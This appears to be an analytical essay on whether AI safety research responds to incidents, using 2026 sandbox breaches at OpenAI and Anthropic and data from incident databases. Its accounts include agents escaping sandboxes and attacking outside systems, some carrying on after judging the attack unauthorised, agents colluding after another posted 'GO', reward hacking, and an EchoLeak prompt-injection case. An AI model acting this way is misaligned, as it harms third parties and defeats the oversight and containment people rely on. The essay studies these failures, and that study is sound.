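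Researchers had described reward hacking by 2016, when OpenAI published the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Since the breach, OpenAI has been expanding training that rewards an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic had begun a similar effort earlier. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems such as being impossible or easy to cheat on. Training against reward hacking is at best a partial remedy, since some faulty tasks still got through, in some cases because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated warnings.

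Safety cases come from older industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to submit a written argument, backed by evidence, that each installation was safe. Researchers had begun adapting the idea to advanced AI by 2024. OpenAI's account of its September incident refers to a safety case for the training run involved.

Outside investigators also have a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the NRC began stationing inspectors at American plants in the late 1970s. Soon after the Hugging Face breach became public, METR proposed a similar approach for AI, in which companies would systematically log agents' misbehaviour and ideally let independent researchers examine the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI gave the three investigators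 six days on its premises. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the breaches and lets employees share confidential information.

These investigators have much less power than nuclear inspectors. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it chose the dates they examined, which were 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the online forum LessWrong, objected that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had been mindful of not discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. But they took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's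 models, and they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show whether OpenAI's new safeguards work, because they did not examine them.

| Safeguard | Earlier research or practice | Position before July 2026 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 1970s | Sandboxes with too few independent barriers | More layers, outgoing traffic more tightly restricted |
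| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 2025 | Used at OpenAI, but not on the tests involved | Required for tool use in training and evaluation |
| Training against reward hacking | Hazard described by 2016 | Used, with known gaps | Wider use, more reward for stopping safely |
| Safety cases | Offshore oil by the 1990s, AI by 2024 | No settled standard for AI | An assumption failed at OpenAI in September |
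| Outside investigators | Nuclear plants in the late 1970s | Mostly testing of models | Access to staff and incident records |

The table mostly supports the selection claim. The companies already had the methods and extended them to work they had treated as less dangerous. A company can therefore use a method and still not apply it where it is needed, so "general use" has to mean more than the number of companies that have adopted it.

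### New research after the breaches

Some of the response was new. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, to find out whether cheating in training could lead to the kind of behaviour seen that summer. In simulated versions of the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

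Anthropic compared the same model before and after the training, so the training probably caused the difference. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the July breaches, and Anthropic had concentrated the bad tasks far more than in normal training. The idea was not entirely new, since Anthropic researchers had reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety work.

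Anthropic also built tests that recreate parts of the breaches. In one, the only way to get the flag is to attack something outside the permitted targets. Anthropic had never run such a test before the breaches. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training explain the improvement, but warns that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

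The coordination between agents is the best candidate for a hazard without a known remedy. Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed collusion between AI systems as a risk in February 2025. OpenAI trains its agents to work together, and it believes some of them extended this cooperation to agents they were supposed to have no contact with. In one exchange, an agent held back because the action looked unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust such instructions. If the tasks work, they would support the development claim, but OpenAI has not yet published results showing that they do.

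This research took only weeks, partly because the companies already had the models, the records and staff who studied reward hacking. They were in a similar position to the laboratory in the earlier example, which needed to learn only two more things. Most of the research was also measurement and explanation, which take less time than showing that a new way of making models safer works in situations the training did not cover.

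### Misalignment or poor engineering

People disagree about what caused the breaches. AI researchers call a model "misaligned" if it pursues something its developers or users did not intend. In July, Anthropic judged that its own breaches were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The company had told Claude to attack a target and had wrongly said that it could not reach the internet, so Claude reasoned as if real computers were part of the exercise.

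*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry blame many of that year's events on security lapses at the companies. If they are right, pausing training or retraining models would not address the cause. The obvious remedies would be to close the connection, remove impossible tasks and act on alerts. OpenAI's own tests partly support this view. When its researchers ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that customers' models normally have, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold. Anthropic had not told its models which systems were off limits, and it admits that a clearer prompt might have prevented its breaches.

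*Anthropic has some alignment problems* takes the opposite view, that every attempt to escape is an alignment failure even if the sandbox holds. On this view, a better sandbox doesn't address the cause, because the model will try again wherever containment is weaker. The records of the Hugging Face breach partly support this. Some agents carried on with the attack after writing that it was probably unauthorised. Others saw the same message board and refused to take part, one of them writing "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." The faulty environment therefore did not make the attack inevitable.

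Anthropic later changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from several points in the original record and altered the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

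Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would probably have helped a good deal with Opus 4.7, but less with Mythos 5. The internal research model's decision to stop had looked reassuring in July, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

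Defenders of the engineering explanation can reply that a test of hacking skill selects for persistence, and that almost nobody uses these models in such conditions. Anthropic agrees that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its breaches. But it argues that a model should still behave well when other safeguards fail, because eventually one will.

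Much of the dispute comes from looking for a single cause. In a fault tree, a breach needs an agent that tries to get out AND a barrier that fails. Suppose that agents try to get out in 2 per cent of 10,000 test runs, and that the barrier fails in 5 per cent of those attempts:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 breaches

If better training makes attempts ten times rarer, the ten breaches fall to one. A barrier that fails a tenth as often has the same effect. With both, the company can expect one breach in 100,000 runs. Since either change would have prevented nine of the ten breaches, it makes little sense to ask what share of them was due to misalignment.

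The two numbers are also connected. An agent that works longer and more inventively will make more attempts and find more gaps, so a barrier that was good enough for last year's models may not contain this year's. Sealing a sandbox fixes only that sandbox, while a better-behaved model is safer everywhere it runs. If newer models try to escape as often as older ones did even when the tests are well built, the instructions are clear and the tasks can be solved, the engineering explanation will look much weaker. If such attempts almost disappear under those conditions, the case for misalignment will be weaker.

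### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI's first round of safeguards, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Instead, it got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

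The first assumption was wrong. In August OpenAI described network controls designed so that no single compromise would open a way to the internet, but in September a single gap did. The company has since added blocks at two separate layers. Either would have prevented the access, so neither can have been in place at the time. OpenAI was still introducing its new controls at the end of August, so the failure may reflect unfinished work more than a flaw in the plan. If so, the run started before the protection its safety case relied on was ready.

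Monitoring worked better in September than in July. In July, nearly two weeks passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. In September, an alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not shut down automatically as OpenAI expected. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) emphasises this failure in its headline. Staff were unsure whether they should stop the run themselves, and did so about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts. If that limit applied here, staff took about five times as long.

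The evidence on training is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that its reward signal already penalised this behaviour, and the company decided not to resume training that model. The penalty had not yet prevented the behaviour, but a penalty makes a behaviour rarer over many attempts, so a single case during training does not show that it would have failed in the end.

The mistake was at least easy to identify, because OpenAI had stated its assumptions in the safety case. Older industries have also had trouble with untested assumptions. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recent safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A safety case for AI agents would be more useful if someone outside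 the team tried to disprove each assumption before the work began.

OpenAI responded with a broader pause than in August. It stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences. The damage in September was much smaller than in July, since the agent only asked a chatbot questions and did not break into any other company. That may be due partly to the new safeguards and partly to luck, because this agent was looking for information about a blogger, while the July agents had been told to find and exploit software flaws.

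One more incident cannot show how much safer OpenAI's tests have become. Better monitoring will also uncover more incidents. To judge the safeguards, outsiders would need to know how many runs took place, how many agents tried to escape, how many succeeded and how long staff took to stop them. OpenAI could publish these numbers without revealing how the agents escaped.

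## Whether AI safety research as a whole follows incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of their tests, so they can count how often their agents try to escape. For AI in general, most incident counts come from lists that people or software compile from the news. Any study of whether safety research follows incidents has to start with these lists, although they are a poor measure of how much harm AI does.

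### Counting incidents

According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on trends in AI, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by about 55 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

Other totals are much larger. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's incident monitor, which uses software to group news reports. The other 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, where editors decide what to include. The OECD monitor's share can be even larger for a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the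 OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

The total for a past year also depends on when somebody looks it up. The AI Incident Database held 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, later took 1,130 incidents from it for the period up to December 2024. The second count is probably higher because editors had kept adding older cases.

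Anyone can send news reports to this database through a web form, and editors check them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that almost all the reports are in English and that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds. One of these people stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out, so the number of articles on an incident partly reflects how long a volunteer kept looking. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may hide their unauthorised use of AI at work, so it rarely reaches the databases.

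A study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* estimated that people report 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. AI researchers can't make a similar estimate because they have no complete list of AI incidents.

Even a perfect count of incidents would partly reflect wider use of AI. ChatGPT's weekly users, for example, increased by 60 per cent between April and October 2025. The number of safety publications has also grown since 2016. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature, attributes part of that growth to the spread of deep learning, though this is an assumption rather than a finding. Comparing the subjects of the papers with the kinds of harm that occur is therefore more informative than comparing totals.

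### Research topics and recorded harms

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, with help from an OpenAI model. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas, such as medicine, misinformation and copyright, where they thought deployed AI posed high risks. If half of a paper's authors worked for one company, that company got credit for half a paper.

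Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers dealt with any of the eight areas. The companies had about 8 papers on misinformation, and the universities had 53. Neither group had studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over its companion chatbots. The companies' safety research focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release.

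These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety, so they do not mean that 4 per cent of the companies' safety research dealt with these areas. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues identified research gaps mainly from lawsuits and from risks that companies had named, not from counts of incidents.

A few papers can also be enough to provide the methods needed in a later incident. A search for work on harmful influence on users, using terms that included "sycophancy" and "reward-hacking", found only about 22 papers from more than five years. Anthropic had published a sycophancy test long before OpenAI needed one in April 2025, and OpenAI had published a way to monitor reward hacking more than a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

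In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers expect with recorded harms. They collected 461,181 "model cards", the pages on which developers describe the models they share on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. The researchers used a language model to extract and sort the risks from the remaining sections, and checked samples by hand. After removing duplicates, they compared the resulting 2,863 risks with 967 from published frameworks and with 869 incidents.

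Developers wrote mostly about technical problems, such as bias and the limits of their models, which together accounted for over half of the recorded harms. The published frameworks put more weight on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15 per cent of incidents. Both sets of documents contained little about malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. The comparison shows which risks people chose to list, but not how much work anyone did on them.

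Piao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in security when they compared 264 AI companies' policies on reports of security flaws with 320 incidents and with academic papers. Companies and academics concentrated on technical flaws, while most incidents involved harmful or false content. Only 18 per cent of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies, and they tended to do so after both research and incidents had drawn attention to those risks. This delay fits the selection claim, but it does not show whether the papers or the incidents led the companies to mention the risks.

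The size of the mismatch also depends on the choice of database. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset compiled from news, the largest category, at about 20 per cent, is AI that lacks capability or robustness, a problem many AI researchers work on. Li and colleagues reviewed 499 incidents involving generative AI and found malicious use in 198 (40 per cent). Someone who used the first dataset would think researchers were better informed about real harm than someone who used the second.

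Preventing some common harms may not take much new research. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues point out that safeguards aimed at the app's users could not have protected the girls pictured, who never used it. They suggest restricting what such tools can produce and checking that the person shown has consented. Across the 1,331 incidents they studied, they linked harm more often to misuse, poor governance or the setting in which people used AI than to defects in the model, although their coders agreed only moderately about causes.

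A mismatch between research and incidents is therefore weak evidence against the development claim. Researchers also have good reason to study rare disasters before they happen. If they had divided their time in proportion to recorded incidents, hardly anyone before 2026 would have studied how AI agents might escape from a sandbox.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics to commercial incentives and a long-standing concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. If they are right, theory and business have influenced this research more than incidents have. But they inferred these motives from published work without asking the researchers. Interviews would be better evidence, although a researcher who started a project in 2022 and saw a related incident in 2025 might later remember the incident as the reason for the project.

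### What organisations say afterwards

An incident could change what a company does without leading to a paper. Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to record public responses from the organisations involved. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found that 48 had reports tagged as responses, 163 reports in all. Most of these reports described the reactions of victims, parents or politicians, or quoted a spokesperson's answer to a journalist. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or user organisation. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The official statements promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what the organisation had learned or would change.

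Incidents were no more likely to draw a response when the developer or deployer was known. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), made up 9 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. For example, after reports in 2023 that pupils at a New Jersey school had shared fake nude images of classmates, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and people called for new laws.

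A company may have made changes without saying so publicly. The data also end in March 2025, before OpenAI explained its flattering update and both companies described their breaches in detail. Those accounts give much more detail about what changed, but they come from only two companies, both under unusually close public scrutiny.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a more formal record, the filings in which companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about important risks. Companies can face legal action if they mislead investors. The researchers sorted incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, using AI models whose labels agreed closely with a person's on samples. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident, and in 45 per cent it did so both times. In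 99 cases, or 5 per cent, it disclosed the risk only afterwards. About 1 per cent of incidents led to a change in wording that clearly referred to the incident.

Even the 99 new disclosures may not be due to the incidents. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as an important risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, so many would have added such warnings anyway. The filings are also weak evidence about research, because a company can improve its safety tests without telling investors.

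### What incident records leave out

News reports rarely contain enough information to explain why an AI system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into the system's design and training, the circumstances of its use, and mistakes in how the agent handled its task. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker obtain private information by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public accounts don't show whether the assistant failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Better detection of hostile instructions might correct the first fault but would do little about the second.

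To distinguish them, an investigator would need the assistant's activity log, including its chain of thought, along with documents on its defences and details of the tools it could use. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies put the less sensitive information in incident reports and reserve the rest for investigators. How long companies store this information also matters. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored users' conversations for 30 days, or up to two years if they broke its rules. It discovered its January 2026 breach in August only because it still had the records of its tests.

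Some laws now require incident reports. Once the European Union's rules on high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. A draft European code for general-purpose models also asked developers to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, but the EU had not explained how to do this when Ezell and colleagues wrote. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An early version of New York's law covered only disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition.

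These laws would give regulators facts that journalists cannot get, but researchers will benefit only if regulators share them. The European reports go to the authorities, not the public. Many near misses will also go unreported, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely used system for collecting them. Even the Hugging Face breach might not have counted under California's definition. It killed and injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

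*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests separate channels for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account, because people who fear punishment may not report incidents. The FAA, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

### Money and people

Funding is another sign of whether incidents influence research, and governments usually announce it sooner after an incident than researchers publish papers. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches as background. The breaches may well have influenced the decision, but the same package included £100 million for an unrelated project, a laboratory to detect and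 track biological threats. According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, AI companies also promised £200 million in credits for using their models.

Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because researchers using AI had found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language much of the web relies on. Governments rarely settle a budget in two days, so the flaw probably did more to help ministers justify the spending than to cause it.

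The institute built much of its capacity before the breaches. In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Because of this earlier investment, Britain already had staff who could test the companies' newest models in the summer of 2026. To estimate the effect of the breaches, researchers would need to know how much funding the institute had expected to receive without them.

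Companies' own spending may have changed more, since OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. But most of that money goes toward using an existing method, not researching new ones.

New money also needs people who can use it. Suppose the institute spends the £120 million over three years, and each researcher costs £200,000 a year, including computing and support. It could employ

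£120 million ÷ 3 ÷ £200,000 = 200 researchers

If the institute hired all 200 researchers from other safety organisations, the number of researchers in the field would not grow. If it trained them from scratch, most of the three years would pass before they finished a doctorate.

The quickest source of new safety researchers is probably people who work on other aspects of AI. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues studied, 8,261 of the 9,439 papers were not about safety and reliability, so many researchers already have much of the relevant knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that they should learn the rest faster than newcomers. They would still need experienced supervisors, and those outside AI companies would need data. Strauss and colleagues point out that university researchers can rarely see the records of AI systems in use, so more money alone would not let them investigate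 incidents. If salaries and vacancies rose after new funding but the amount of research did not, that would suggest a shortage of trained people.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would start from a list of hazards, so that it included those that never led to a famous incident. Researchers could divide the 24 types of risk into about 200 narrower hazards, such as an email assistant obeying hidden instructions. For each hazard, they would record when someone first showed that a remedy worked. They would also record how many papers appeared each month, how many companies used the remedy and how widely people used the AI systems concerned. They would date papers by their first public draft, since journals can take a year or more to publish them.

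They would then match each hazard that had a widely reported incident with one that had no such incident but had attracted similar research and was equally common in use. A difference-in-differences calculation could compare the two groups. Some serious incidents become public in the same week as an election or the start of a war, which allows a further check. If research grew after heavily covered incidents but not after equally harmful ones that newspapers largely ignored, publicity would be the likely cause.

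Extra papers on hazards that have had famous incidents would show that incidents attract research. For the development claim to hold, that research must also produce methods that people use.

| Measure | Expected if incidents develop methods | Expected if incidents select methods |
|---|---|---|
| First working remedy | Usually after the incident | Usually before the incident |
| Use of known remedies | No clear prediction | Rises faster than for matched hazards |
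| Hazards with no remedy | A remedy arrives sooner than for matched hazards | Restrictions or delay, and a remedy arrives no sooner |

If the two groups of hazards did not differ on any of these measures, something else, such as commercial interest, would probably be directing both research and adoption.

The study would need to cover many hazards because the numbers for each are small. The 22 papers on harmful influence amount to about four a year, and at that rate chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in 20. The people who date the remedies should also not know when the incidents happened, because deciding when a method has been shown to work takes judgment, as it did with collision warnings for aircraft.

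Company secrecy would be harder to overcome. If a company developed a monitor in 2025 but described it only after the breaches of 2026, the study would wrongly count it as a response to them. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to check the dates.
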